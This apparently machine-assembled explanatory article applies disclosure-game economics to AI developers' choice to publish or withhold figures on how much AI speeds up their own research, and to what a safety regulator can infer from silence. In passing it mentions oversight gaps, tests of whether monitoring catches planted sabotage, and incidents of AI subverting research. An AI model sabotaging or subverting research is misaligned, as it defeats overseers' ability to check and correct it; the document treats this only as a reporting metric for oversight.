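# Voluntary disclosure of AI research acceleration: does a developer's silence signal bad news?

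## What is an acceleration figure, and why does it matter who chooses to publish it?

An acceleration figure is a number or statement of how much AI speeds up a developer's own AI research. The companies that build the most capable AI models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, use those models to help build the next ones. Outsiders can only estimate how much faster this makes the research, because the code, experiments and staff are inside the companies. Developers publish some acceleration figures and keep others private, and the choice is largely theirs. Economic theory about such choices grew out of the study of markets where the seller knows more about the goods than the buyer does.

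### What AI research consists of

AI research and development (R&D) covers the work from an idea for a better model to the finished model. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, divide it into four activities. Researchers choose which ideas to pursue after coming up with them, design experiments (mostly by writing code and preparing data), run the experiments on large clusters of chips, and analyze the results. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, breaks the same work into over sixty tasks in six categories and rates each task from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the task from start to finish with little or no human involvement).

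AI can speed up any of these tasks, but so far it has done so unevenly. Most of the change comes from coding agents, programs that write, run and correct code over many steps. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the output of the company's own agents by Epoch AI's categories. Code for research and infrastructure dominated in January 2026, and by August the agents were also doing much more technical troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs. High-level planning remained a minimal share. So the claim that "AI speeds up our research" can be true of one step and false of the next, and an acceleration figure depends heavily on which step it measures.

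### Four quantities that share a name

Acceleration can mean how much more an individual researcher gets done with AI than without it, often called uplift. Companies usually measure uplift by asking their staff, who are poor judges of it. In a 2025 trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower, as Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, recounts. Inexperience with the tools explains part of this result. METR (2026) later gave little weight to a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports, citing its sample size and framing among other faults. Anthropic researchers' estimate of a roughly fourfold gain is likely too high, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026).

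Code and experiments are much easier to count. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. But a line of code doesn't represent a fixed amount of work. In METR's trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, and Kwa describes colleagues producing tools that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Experiment counts have a similar problem. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments in 2026 than before, but they also had many more chips to run them on.

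The success rate on delegated tasks is the share of jobs handed to an agent that the agent completes. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that OpenAI's rate was 46% for jobs that would take a person two to four hours. This number depends on which jobs people hand over. If researchers respond to better agents by giving them harder jobs, the rate can stay flat while the agents do more of the work. It also depends on how much human help is allowed before a task no longer counts as a success. In OpenAI's data for the first half of 2026, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

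An acceleration figure can also describe how fast each new model improves on the last, compared with some earlier period. Safety regulators care about this quantity most, and it is the hardest to measure. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR put Anthropic's pace in autumn 2026 at about twice its earlier level, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks. Even a reliable number would not show how much of the gain came from AI and how much from extra chips or staff.

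AI can raise a researcher's productivity much more than it speeds up model improvement. Suppose a lab improves its model one project at a time, and each project needs the results of the one before. A project takes 20 days, with 2 days of a researcher's work followed by 18 days of training and testing that occupy all of the lab's chips. If AI makes the researcher four times as productive, the 2 days of work shrink to half a day and the project takes 18.5 days. A staff survey would show a productivity gain of 300%, but the model would improve only about 8% faster (20/18.5 ≈ 1.08). Even if the researcher's work took no time at all, the project would still take 18 days, and the model would improve only 11% faster.

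*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) builds a general model of research around the same logic. In this model, the speed-up depends on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are elsewhere.

Real laboratories are more flexible than the 20-day example allows, since a researcher with time to spare can design better experiments and waste fewer chips. Kwa works through a case that allows for some of this flexibility. Let M be the factor by which code output grows and β the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. In a standard economic model of production, a researcher's total output then grows by a factor of M^β. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, that is √8 ≈ 2.83. To estimate the overall pace of research, Kwa borrows a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which pace grows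 with the 0.55th power of labor and chips account for the rest, which gives 2.83^0.55 ≈ 1.77. Eight times the code therefore yields less than three times the researcher output and less than twice the pace, and a developer could call any of the three "acceleration" in a press release. The calculation assumes that new code is as good as old code, and others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

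Estimates differ on how much individual productivity must rise to double the overall pace. On Kwa's numbers, an uplift of about 3.5 would be enough. Anthropic has estimated that doubling the pace would take about ten times the uplift it observes. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (Mythos is an Anthropic model) rejects that estimate because a fortyfold speed-up of labor would far more than double the pace. Because the estimates differ so widely, outsiders can't work out how fast the models are improving from a published productivity figure.

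Bottlenecks can also ease suddenly. Chan and colleagues warn that AI could take over most research tasks while a single human activity still limits overall progress, and that automating this last activity could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the metrics. Something similar can happen in the 20-day lab if someone finds a method that cuts the 18 days of computing to 4.5. The project then takes 5 days and the model improves 3.7 times as fast as it did just before the change, but the researcher's uplift is still four.

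### Why fast acceleration worries a safety regulator

A safety regulator here means a public body that can inspect a developer, demand safeguards or delay its work. Its basic worry is a feedback loop in which better models do better research, which produces better models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that if each advance speeds up the next, decades of progress could happen in years. Experts disagree about whether this will happen. AI forecasting experts gave a median probability of 20%, and skilled generalist forecasters 8%, that the next few years would fit six years' worth of progress (2018 to 2024) into two. Both probabilities are still high for an agency that can take years to write its rules.

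Faster AI research matters more if other things don't keep pace, and Chan and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that they will. Safety is harder to measure than capability, so AI may speed up safety research less, and dangerous abilities could arrive before the defenses against them. Displaced workers still need time to retrain, and governments need time to understand a technology before they respond to it. Inside the company, AI agents produce more code and decisions than people can check, while people lose the hands-on knowledge that checking requires. The result is what Chan and colleagues call an oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the research process needs and how much it gets. They add that automation could also narrow the gap, because agents leave detailed logs and can free up researchers to do more checking. Faster progress would also bring AI's benefits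 sooner. A high acceleration figure is therefore a reason to look closely, but far from proof that something has gone wrong.

Developers accept at least part of this reasoning. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI compresses two years of past progress into one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's July 2026 models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist has called for mandatory safety rules because of the dangers of accelerating progress.

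A high figure is therefore unfavorable for a developer that faces such a regulator. This is an odd position for a technology company, since the same figure may please its investors.

### What outsiders would like to know

Developers could report much more than they do. Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics and rate how sensitive each would be to share.

| Type | Metric | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
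| Experiments | AI performance on research tasks | Low |
| | The same, against humans and human–AI teams | Low to moderate |
| | Tests of whether oversight catches planted sabotage | Low to moderate |
| | Tests for misaligned behavior | Low to moderate |
| | Yearly fall in the computing needed for a given performance | Low to moderate |
| Surveys | Staff views on AI use and productivity | Low |
| | AI's role in high-stakes decisions | High |
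| Operations | How researchers spend their time | Low to moderate |
| | Defects in AI-generated work | Moderate to high |
| | Incidents of AI subverting research | Moderate to high |
| Organization | Researcher headcount and performance | Moderate to high |
| | How the company divides its computing among activities | High |
| | Computing's share of R&D spending | Moderate |
| | What AI systems may do without human approval | Moderate to high |

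Three of these roughly match quantities that developers already discuss. Staff surveys capture individual productivity, performance on research tasks resembles success on delegated work, and the fall in required computing tracks the rate at which models improve. Code volume, the easiest figure to produce, has no row of its own and appears only as one possible proxy for a researcher's performance.

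For more sensitive figures, the paper recommends that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly limited to industry-wide totals. The four candidates it names are AI's role in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, how computing is divided, and the share of spending that goes to computing. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, favor a similar split, with summaries for the public and details for regulators and trusted third parties. A few laws already require private reports of some kind. Confidentiality works well for a developer that fears helping its rivals, but it doesn't help one that fears the regulator. Charnock and colleagues concede that summaries cannot remove the risk that regulators will find a company's practices concerning.

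As long as reporting stays optional, the published numbers will be a skewed sample. Chan and colleagues expect companies to advertise strong AI performance on research tasks to customers and recruits, and remark that weak results "could be omitted or selectively reported". A weak result here means the AI did badly, which would reassure a safety regulator. They also raise the opposite danger, that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention. So a missing number could be embarrassingly low or alarmingly high, depending on whether the developer was thinking of customers and recruits or of regulators.

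### The disclosure game

Economists would describe this as a game between a sender, who may know something, and a receiver, who doesn't know it but has to act anyway. Here the sender is the developer and the receiver is the regulator. The developer may have a figure for its own acceleration, or it may never have measured it. If it has a figure, it can show it or keep quiet. Showing it when no rule requires it is called voluntary disclosure.

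In the basic version of the game, the figure is hard evidence, meaning that the developer can withhold it but cannot fake it. A chief executive's remark that research is "not much faster" is not hard evidence, because anyone can say that without consequence. An audited record of how quickly successive models improved comes much closer. Most acceleration figures fall between the two, because developers collect the data themselves and outsiders have trouble checking it.

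An outside evaluator can make the evidence more reliable, but the developer may still decide how much of it the public sees. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators access to internal data and kept the right to redact anything not already public. It then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the material could accelerate other developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions, so its readers know that something is missing. When a developer publishes nothing, a regulator does not know whether it is withholding evidence.

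That regulator can respond to a figure if the developer publishes one. Otherwise, it must guess what the developer is withholding and decide on that basis whether to inspect, demand safeguards or leave the developer alone. The developer knows this, so it compares its actual figure with the regulator's likely guess before deciding whether to publish. How the regulator should interpret silence therefore depends on which developers stay silent, which in turn depends on how they expect the regulator to interpret it. Can the regulator interpret silence correctly despite this circularity?

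## Why would silence ever reveal bad news?

Under strict conditions, a regulator can infer bad news from a developer's silence. A developer with low acceleration publishes its figure so that the regulator doesn't mistake it for one with high acceleration. The developers that remain silent then look worse as a group, which gives the best of them a reason to publish too. This continues until only the developer with the highest figure has nothing to gain by publishing, so its silence reveals that its figure is the highest. Economists call this process unraveling. The regulator makes the skeptical inference when it treats silence as a sign of unfavorable information.

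### From takeover bids to regulated firms

The argument grew out of work on disclosure laws. Hart and Grossman (1980), in *Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids*, analyzed takeovers in which the law requires a bidder to state its purpose in buying shares. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, generalized their result to any seller who knows more about a product than the buyer does. Economists already knew that such markets could go wrong when sellers of good products cannot set themselves apart, because good and bad products then sell at the same price. Grossman asked what happens when sellers can prove the quality of their products.

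His example is a box of apples. Buyers know that the box holds at most 100 and that the seller has counted them. The seller may not lie, but he may be vague or say nothing. Suppose he says that the box contains at least six apples. Buyers should conclude that it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. By the same logic, a seller who says nothing has an empty box. Buyers always assume the worst that is consistent with what the seller says, so he does best to tell them everything.

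Grossman deliberately made it hard for the buyers in his model to interpret the seller's silence. The seller is a monopolist, so no competitor pressures him to be honest. The buyers deal with him only once, so they cannot learn from experience what his silence usually means and must infer it from his motives alone. A regulator is in a similar position with AI developers, which are few and have only a short record of publishing acceleration figures.

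Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, recast the argument as a "persuasion game" between an interested party and a decision maker. His examples include a regulated firm and its regulator. The interested party has several pieces of data and may report or conceal each one, but may not misreport any. Milgrom's proof is close to Grossman's, as he acknowledges, but he added a precise definition of "good news". One piece of evidence is more favorable than another if it leads to a more optimistic view of the product whatever the decision maker believed beforehand. Without a ranking like this, it would be unclear what it means to assume the worst about undisclosed evidence.

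Milgrom also ruled out an outcome in which the buyer ignores everything the salesman reports and the salesman therefore reports nothing useful. This is an equilibrium in the ordinary sense, because neither can gain by changing course alone. Milgrom thought it unnatural, so he required the buyer to act in his own interest on any report he receives, even an unexpected one. Under the same requirement, a regulator that receives solid proof of slow progress has to use it.

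Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that bringing out the truth may not require competition among interested parties. The decision maker must then think strategically and be well informed about both the relevant variables and what the parties want. If the decision maker is naive or poorly informed, competition is not generally enough, though it helps more when the parties' interests are sharply opposed. As the economists Gentzkow and Kamenica summarize one of the paper's points, everything comes out if, whatever the truth is, some informed party wants it known. Such a party is hard to find when the acceleration figure is high. A competitor might be glad to publish the figure but doesn't have the data, so the regulator has to rely mainly on its own skepticism.

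### An example with five developers

Suppose five developers have true accelerations of 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0, where 3.0 means that a developer's models are improving three times as fast as in an earlier period. The regulator knows these five values and that every developer has measured its own, but not which developer has which value. The higher its estimate of a developer's acceleration, the more harshly it treats that developer, so each developer wants a low estimate. Publishing costs nothing, and nobody can fake a figure.

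If all five stay silent, the regulator's best guess for each is the average, 2.0. The developers at 1.0 and 1.5 can improve on that by publishing. The other three average 2.5, so the developer at 2.0 now has a reason to publish too, which it didn't before. The remaining two average 2.75, so the one at 2.5 also publishes.

| Still silent | Regulator's estimate for a silent developer | Who gains by publishing |
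|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5, 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 and 1.5 |
| 2.0, 2.5, 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 2.5, 3.0 | 2.75 | 2.5 |
| 3.0 | 3.0 | Nobody |

The rows are steps in an argument and need not happen one after another. Each developer can work through the whole table in advance and publish on the first day. The same reasoning applies if the regulator faces a single developer and doesn't know which of the five figures that developer has. Economists call these possibilities the developer's "types".

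A silent group is stable only if all its members have the highest figure. If their figures differ, the regulator assumes the group's average for each of them, and the developer with the lowest figure would rather publish because it is below that average. If they all share a figure below the highest, say 2.0, the regulator reads silence as 2.0, and developers at 2.5 and 3.0 would stop publishing to get that lower estimate.

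### The general argument

Real figures need not fall on five neat values. Suppose acceleration can lie anywhere between 1.0 and 3.0, and let s be the regulator's estimate for a silent developer. A developer whose figure is below s does better by publishing, and one whose figure is above s does better by staying silent. The silent developers are therefore the ones between s and 3.0. If the regulator reasons correctly, its estimate equals their average:

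s = E[x | x ≥ s]

Here x is true acceleration, and the right-hand side is the average of x among developers at or above s. If some of these developers are above s and none are below it, their average is higher than s. The two sides can therefore be equal only when s is at its maximum, 3.0. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, proves the mirror image of this result for a firm that wants investors to think its value is high, and shows that no other equilibrium exists.

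If every figure in the range is equally likely, the average of the silent developers is halfway between s and 3.0, so each step halves the remaining distance to 3.0. The estimate rises from 2.0 to 2.5, 2.75 and 2.875, and after ten steps it is about 2.999. Jiang's lecture slides on disclosure, *Module 4*, apply the same steps to a firm worth between 0 and 1. The price that investors would pay for a silent firm falls from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8 and on toward zero.

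Milgrom's proof, applied to the example, covers all developers at once rather than step by step. In equilibrium, the regulator never overestimates a developer, because a developer facing an overestimate would publish its true figure. A regulator that reasons correctly also gets the average right across all the developers it might face. Since it overestimates none of them, underestimating even one would make its average too low, so every estimate must be correct.

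The developer at 3.0 is indifferent between publishing and staying silent, because the regulator will conclude that its figure is 3.0 either way. The theory therefore does not predict which it will choose. Either choice fits Milgrom's definition of full disclosure, which requires only that a strategy conceal nothing that matters to the decision.

Developers close to the worst case gain little from publishing. In the first row of the table, publishing lowers the regulator's estimate for the developer at 1.0 by a full point. In the third row, it lowers the estimate for the developer at 2.5 by only a quarter of a point. With a continuous range, the gain shrinks toward zero near the top of the range, so even a small disclosure cost would stop the unraveling before it got there.

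The regulator also needs to know roughly how bad the worst case could be. Suppose it adds a sixth possibility to the original five, a developer with tenfold acceleration, and gives it a probability of 1%, with the rest divided equally. Its estimate of a silent developer's acceleration starts at 2.08. The estimate rises to 2.93 once the three lowest types have published and to 3.34 once the fourth has, so the developer at 3.0 publishes too. Only the tenfold developer is still silent, so the regulator infers tenfold acceleration from silence, even though it started out thinking this very unlikely. The probability of the worst case hardly matters, because the inference depends on all the other types publishing. Milgrom notes that if there is no worst case, his game has no equilibrium of this kind. That is a problem for acceleration, which has no obvious maximum. A regulator that thinks threefold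 is the limit would draw a very different conclusion from the same silence than one that cannot rule out tenfold.

A developer may also have more evidence than the regulator can absorb. In another version of Milgrom's game, the buyer has time for only some of the data. The salesman shows the most favorable pieces, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst piece he has seen. Suppose a developer has run ten equally informative tests of how fast its models are improving, and the regulator can examine three. The developer shows the three lowest results, which are 1.1, 1.2 and 1.4. The regulator should conclude that the other seven are 1.4 or higher. It isn't misled, but it learns less than it would from examining all ten.

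### What the result assumes

Each of these conditions does some of the work:

1. The developer has the evidence. A developer that has never measured its acceleration has nothing to publish, however low the true figure is.
2. The regulator knows that the developer has the evidence. If it is unsure, a developer with a high figure can pass for one that never measured.
3. Disclosure is free. Otherwise a developer publishes only when a better estimate is worth more to it than the disclosure cost, and silence no longer singles out the worst type.
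4. Nobody can fake the evidence. If a developer with a high figure could publish a low one, the regulator would have no reason to believe any figure.
5. The developer's payoff moves strictly in one known direction with the regulator's estimate. This tells the regulator which figures a developer would want to hide, and gives every type except the worst a reason to separate itself from those above it.
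6. The regulator draws the inference. If it treats silent developers as average, every developer with an above-average figure gains by staying silent.

The original papers acknowledge several of these assumptions. Milgrom says his model takes the second one to an extreme, since the buyer can in effect check the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggests a variant in which the buyer cannot tell how many pieces of data the salesman has, but does not pursue it. This is a serious gap when applying the model to AI developers, because outsiders often don't know which measurements a company has made.

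Grossman also built a second model for cases where the fourth assumption fails. A car buyer cannot easily verify how well a manufacturer built the car, but anyone can see whether it breaks down. A seller can therefore offer a warranty that pays the buyer if it does. Good sellers can afford a full warranty, so buyers become suspicious of anyone who offers less. A rough equivalent for an AI developer would be to say that its progress is slow and agree to burdensome safeguards if its next models improve faster than it said. This would work only if outsiders could measure the improvement afterwards and the developer could not hide it by holding models back.

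The fifth assumption has two requirements, the first of which is that everyone knows which direction is bad. This fails if the regulator can't tell whether a developer cares more about regulators or investors. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) covers a related problem, in which the company, rather than the regulator, is unsure what its audience wants to hear.

The second requirement is that every change in the estimate matters to the developer. If the regulator acts only at a trigger of 2.0 and treats everyone at or above it alike, developers at 1.0 and 1.5 still publish to show that they are below the trigger. The developer at 2.0 gains nothing by proving that it isn't at 3.0, so it may as well stay silent. Silence then shows that a developer has reached the trigger, but not how far above it the developer is. That may be enough for the regulator to act, but not to decide which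 developer to inspect first.

### The case against mandatory disclosure

If sellers reveal everything on their own, a law forcing them to seems pointless. Grossman concluded that when conveying information costs nothing, "there is no role for government intervention to encourage disclosure." A buyer who wants to know a particular fact can ask for it and treat a refusal as the worst possible answer.

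He thought such laws could even do harm. American securities law requires a company that issues new stock to disclose every fact that matters to a purchaser. If something later goes wrong, purchasers can sue and claim the company left out a relevant fact. Companies protect themselves by disclosing an enormous amount, some of it irrelevant, and buyers have to pay for the work of interpreting it. The disclosures can become so noisy that buyers can no longer use them to tell good companies from bad ones.

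Grossman did see an apparent benefit where buyers don't know what to ask. A house has so many possible defects that it is cheaper for the seller to report the ones he knows about than to vouch for everything else. Acceleration falls between the house and the box of apples. A regulator knows to ask about the pace of model improvement, but it may not know which internal measurement would show it best.

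He also told readers to view his policy conclusion "with extreme caution", because the theorem fails when disclosure is costly. Later economists also treated the policy question as open. In *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, Milgrom (2008) revisited persuasion games to ask what role laws and regulations could play in improving markets. In *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, Dranove and Jin (2010) started from the fact that unraveling often fails, and asked whether governments should then make disclosure mandatory.

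If all six assumptions held for AI developers, a regulator would not need a reporting rule. It could name the figure it wanted, such as the pace of model improvement over the past year, and assume the worst about any developer that did not provide it. Every developer except the worst would then publish, so the regulator would learn nothing new from a mandate. The regulator would still need a way to punish false figures, because Grossman's argument depends on sellers being unable to lie.

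The same reading would apply to partial disclosures. If a developer published how much code its staff merged but not how fast its models improved, the regulator would assume the fastest pace it thought possible. It would likewise assume that redactions, including Anthropic's in the METR assessment, hid the worst plausible numbers. Under the six assumptions, only a developer with those numbers would redact. But if Anthropic redacted to avoid helping rivals, as it said, disclosure had a competitive downside, and the redactions are much weaker evidence of high acceleration than the theorem implies.

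## What changes when the regulator cannot tell whether the developer has a figure?

If the regulator cannot tell whether a developer has measured its acceleration, unraveling stops partway. Developers with low figures still publish them, but those with high figures stay silent because the regulator cannot tell them apart from developers that have nothing to publish. Silence is still bad news, but the regulator can no longer infer the worst case from it. How bad the news is depends largely on p, the probability the regulator assigns to the developer being informed, meaning that it has evidence about its own acceleration.

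### An excuse that anyone can use

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold facts, such as a forecast of annual earnings, whose release would change the share price but not the firm's future earnings. Grossman's and Milgrom's argument implies that managers should release such facts, yet people commonly believed that managers were reluctant to. Dye offered two theories. Later researchers built on the one in which investors do not know whether managers have the information, and managers without it cannot prove that they lack it.

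*Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) models investors who cannot tell whether a silent manager has no information or is withholding bad news. The result is partial disclosure, in which managers release some of what they know and withhold the rest.

A developer with an alarming figure can claim that it has never measured its acceleration, and the regulator cannot distinguish this from a true claim. Smith points out that the model also covers a manager who has the information but cannot convey it credibly. A developer in that position counts as uninformed for the regulator's purposes.

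Suppose each of the five developers from the previous section, with accelerations of 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0, has only a 75% chance of having measured its figure. If every informed developer published, silence would mean that a developer had no figure, and the regulator would estimate its acceleration at the average, 2.0. An informed developer at 2.5 or 3.0 would then do better to stay silent. Once the regulator allows for this, its estimate for a silent developer rises to 2.41. That is still below 2.5, so both stay silent and the unraveling stops.

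### Finding the cutoff

The calculation is simpler if acceleration is equally likely to take any value between 1.0 and 3.0. As before, the developer wants the regulator's estimate to be low, publishing is free, and nobody can fake a figure. The numbers are illustrative.

Let c be the disclosure cutoff, the figure at which an informed developer is indifferent between publishing and staying silent. Informed developers below c publish, and those above it do not. The silent group then has two parts:

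- uninformed developers, who make up a share 1 − p of all developers and whose acceleration averages 2;
- informed developers above c, who make up a share p(3 − c)/2 of all developers and whose acceleration averages (3 + c)/2.

The regulator's estimate for a silent developer, s, is the average over both parts:

s = [2(1 − p) + p · (3 − c)/2 · (3 + c)/2] / [(1 − p) + p(3 − c)/2]

A developer exactly at the cutoff gets an estimate of c if it publishes and s if it stays silent. It is indifferent when c = s. Substituting c for s and rearranging gives

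(1 − p)(c − 2) = p(3 − c)²/4

The two sides of the equation represent opposite effects on the regulator's estimate. Uninformed developers lower it, because their values are on average c − 2 below it. Informed developers that withhold their figures raise it. They make up a share (3 − c)/2 of all informed developers, and their values are on average (3 − c)/2 above the estimate, so multiplying the two gives the squared term. At the cutoff, the two effects are equal. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski (2010), in *Inference from non-disclosure*, write the condition in the same form for any distribution of values.

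Solving for c gives

c = 1 + 2(1 − √(1 − p))/p

For p = 0.75, the square root is 0.5, so c = 1 + 2(0.5)/0.75 ≈ 2.33.

There is only one such cutoff. As c rises from 2 to 3, the left side of the balance equation grows from zero and the right side shrinks to zero, so they meet exactly once. They cannot meet at or below 2, where the left side is zero or negative and the right side is positive. The cutoff, which equals the regulator's estimate after silence, is therefore always above the average of 2. Smith proves the equivalent result for any continuous distribution with a lowest and a highest value. The estimate is above the average because the developers that publish all have figures below the estimate, which leaves a silent group that is worse than average.

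Firms in Dye's model want a high valuation, so they disclose high figures and withhold low ones, whereas a developer here would prefer to show the regulator a low figure. Jorgensen and Kirschenheiter studied a case closer to the developer's in *Risk Disclosures with Asymmetric Information and Costly Investment in Information Technology*. In their model, investors prefer low risk, and managers may or may not know how risky their firm's future cash flows are. Managers who know publish low figures and withhold high ones, with a cutoff at or above the average. Neither full disclosure nor complete silence is an equilibrium.

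The same reasoning leads to steps like those of unraveling, but they end early. Suppose p = 0.75 and the regulator initially reads silence as 2.0. Informed developers above 2.0 withhold, which raises the correct estimate to 2.30. Those between 2.0 and 2.30 now publish, and the estimate rises to 2.333 and stays there. It does not reach 3.0 because uninformed developers have no figure to publish, so they remain silent however high the estimate gets.

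| p | Cutoff, and estimate after silence | Informed developers that withhold | All developers that are silent | Silent developers that are informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.17 | 41% | 71% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 2.33 | 33% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.96 | 2.67 | 17% | 20% | 80% |
| 0.99 | 2.82 | 9% | 10% | 90% |

In the row for p = 0.75, half of the silent developers have no figure and average 2.0. The other half are hiding figures that average 2.67. The regulator's estimate of 2.33 is right for the group, but it is a third of a point too high for a typical developer with no figure and a third of a point too low for a typical one hiding a figure. The silence of fast developers raises the regulator's estimate for a slow developer that never measured. This gives the slow developer a reason to start measuring, although a developer that expects bad news has a reason not to. The basic model leaves out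 the choice of whether to measure.

When p = 0.75, silent developers have an average acceleration of 2.33, but half of them are above 2.5, compared with a quarter of developers overall. A regulator with a trigger of 2.5 that looked only at the average would conclude that silent developers are below the trigger, and would be wrong about half of them. It could instead act on the probability that a silent developer is above the trigger, but that would change developers' reasons to publish, and the cutoff would move.

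### Why withholding fades so slowly

In the example, 9% of informed developers still withhold their figure even when the regulator is 99% sure that the developer has one (p = 0.99). As p rises from 0.96 to 0.99, the share of uninformed developers falls by three quarters, from 4% to 1%, but the share of informed developers that withhold falls by only about half.

Among developers that have a figure, the share that withholds it is √(1 − p)/(1 + √(1 − p)), which is close to the square root of the uninformed share when that share is small. To bring withholding down to 1%, p would have to be about 0.9999. The square root comes from the squared term in the balance equation. When p is close to 1, the regulator's estimate after silence is already high, so a developer that withholds has a figure only slightly above it. At p = 0.99, for example, the estimate is 2.82, and a developer at 2.9 that stays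 silent hardly raises the silent group's average. A very small number of uninformed developers can therefore offset many such cases.

Withholding at p = 0.99 matters little to the regulator, because the developers that withhold all have figures between 2.82 and 3.0, and treating each of them as 2.82 is a small error. Full unraveling requires near-certainty that the developer has a figure, but silence is a strong signal well below that level. At p = 0.1, however, the estimate is about 2.03 after silence, so the regulator learns almost nothing from a developer's silence.

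When the developer may not have a figure, an unlikely worst case no longer dominates the regulator's estimate. In the earlier example with a 1% chance of tenfold acceleration, the estimate after silence is only about 2.56 if p is 0.75 instead of 1. Without the tenfold possibility, it was 2.41. The extreme case still raises the estimate, but roughly in proportion to its probability, because the silent group now includes many ordinary developers.

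The regulator's estimate after silence depends on the range of acceleration it considers possible. If it thought that acceleration could lie anywhere between 0.5 and 3.5, the average would still be 2.0, but with p = 0.75 the estimate after silence would rise from 2.33 to 2.5, because silent developers could be withholding higher figures. The proportion of informed developers that withhold would stay at one third. Smith derives the same property for the normal distribution, where the probability of disclosure depends on neither the average nor the spread. A regulator can therefore learn something about p from how many developers publish, but nothing about how fast the silent ones are moving.

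### The minimum principle

The cutoff is also useful to a regulator that isn't sure how developers decide what to publish. *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements* (Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer, 2011) showed that in Dye's setting, the market's equilibrium valuation of a silent firm is the lowest that any disclosure policy could justify, a result known as the minimum principle. With acceleration, a high figure is the bad news, so the regulator's equilibrium estimate after silence is the highest that any disclosure policy could justify.

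The next table shows this for p = 0.75. Each row gives the correct estimate for a silent developer if informed developers use a particular cutoff, whether or not using it is in their interest.

| Informed developers publish figures below | Correct estimate after silence |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (nobody publishes) | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 2.17 |
| 2.0 | 2.30 |
| 2.33 (equilibrium) | 2.33 |
| 2.5 | 2.32 |
| 2.75 | 2.24 |
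| 3.0 (everyone informed publishes) | 2.00 |

The peak is at the equilibrium because of which developers choose to be silent. The silent group always includes the uninformed developers. Adding an informed developer whose figure is above the group's average raises that average, and adding one whose figure is below lowers it. The average is therefore highest when the group includes every informed developer above it and none below it. The informed developers above the average are also the ones that prefer to be silent, so by acting in their own interest, informed developers make silence look as bad as it can.

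The principle holds for all policies, including ones without a cutoff. Even if some developers publish out of habit, others follow their lawyers' advice and a few never publish anything, silence alone cannot justify an estimate above 2.33, as long as the regulator is right about p and the range of figures. A regulator that believes p is 0.75 but reads silence as 3.0 is too skeptical.

In a 2011 draft of a paper on timing, Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz proved a more general version of the principle, for any two groups of which one can disclose and the other cannot. In their examples, higher values are better. Suppose the values of those who cannot disclose are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the other group has the same spread, its best members disclose and the average among everyone who stays silent falls below 0.5. If the other group's values all lie between 0.5 and 1, every member discloses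 and the average stays at 0.5. When interpreting silence, a regulator can therefore disregard informed developers whose figures are bound to be reassuring, because they will have disclosed them. Kremer, Schreiber and Skrzypacz extended the principle to repeated disclosure in *Disclosing a Random Walk* (2023), calling it the "suspicious belief principle".

### When news arrives from outside

Regulators can also learn about a developer's progress from outside evaluators, competitors' reports of their own progress, employees and investors. *A Theory of Investors' Disclosure* (Gao and Lu, 2024) models an investor who may or may not have found evidence about a firm. The investor can bet on the share price rising or falling before publishing, so good and bad news are both profitable. The investor therefore always publishes an initial finding, and silence means the investor has found nothing. Further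 evidence about how to interpret that finding comes out only if it would move the price a lot. Dye's excuse, that a silent sender may have nothing to disclose, protects a sender that wants to push opinion in one direction, as a developer facing a safety regulator does.

Bad news from outside can lead a developer to publish a figure it would otherwise withhold, because the regulator then infers a higher figure from silence. Suppose, with p = 0.75, that an evaluator establishes that a developer's acceleration is at least 2.0. The possible range shrinks to between 2.0 and 3.0, and the cutoff above which the developer stays silent rises from 2.33 to 2.67. A developer with a figure of 2.5 would have stayed silent before the news. Now it publishes, because the regulator would otherwise estimate its acceleration at 2.67.

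Jung and Kwon saw that a disclosure made after bad outside news suggests that the manager was withholding the information. A developer that produces a figure of 2.5 the week after a worrying outside report probably had it all along, though the report might have prompted the developer to run a measurement for the first time. A dated record would show which happened, which is one reason for a regulator to ask when a developer obtained a figure as well as what it is.

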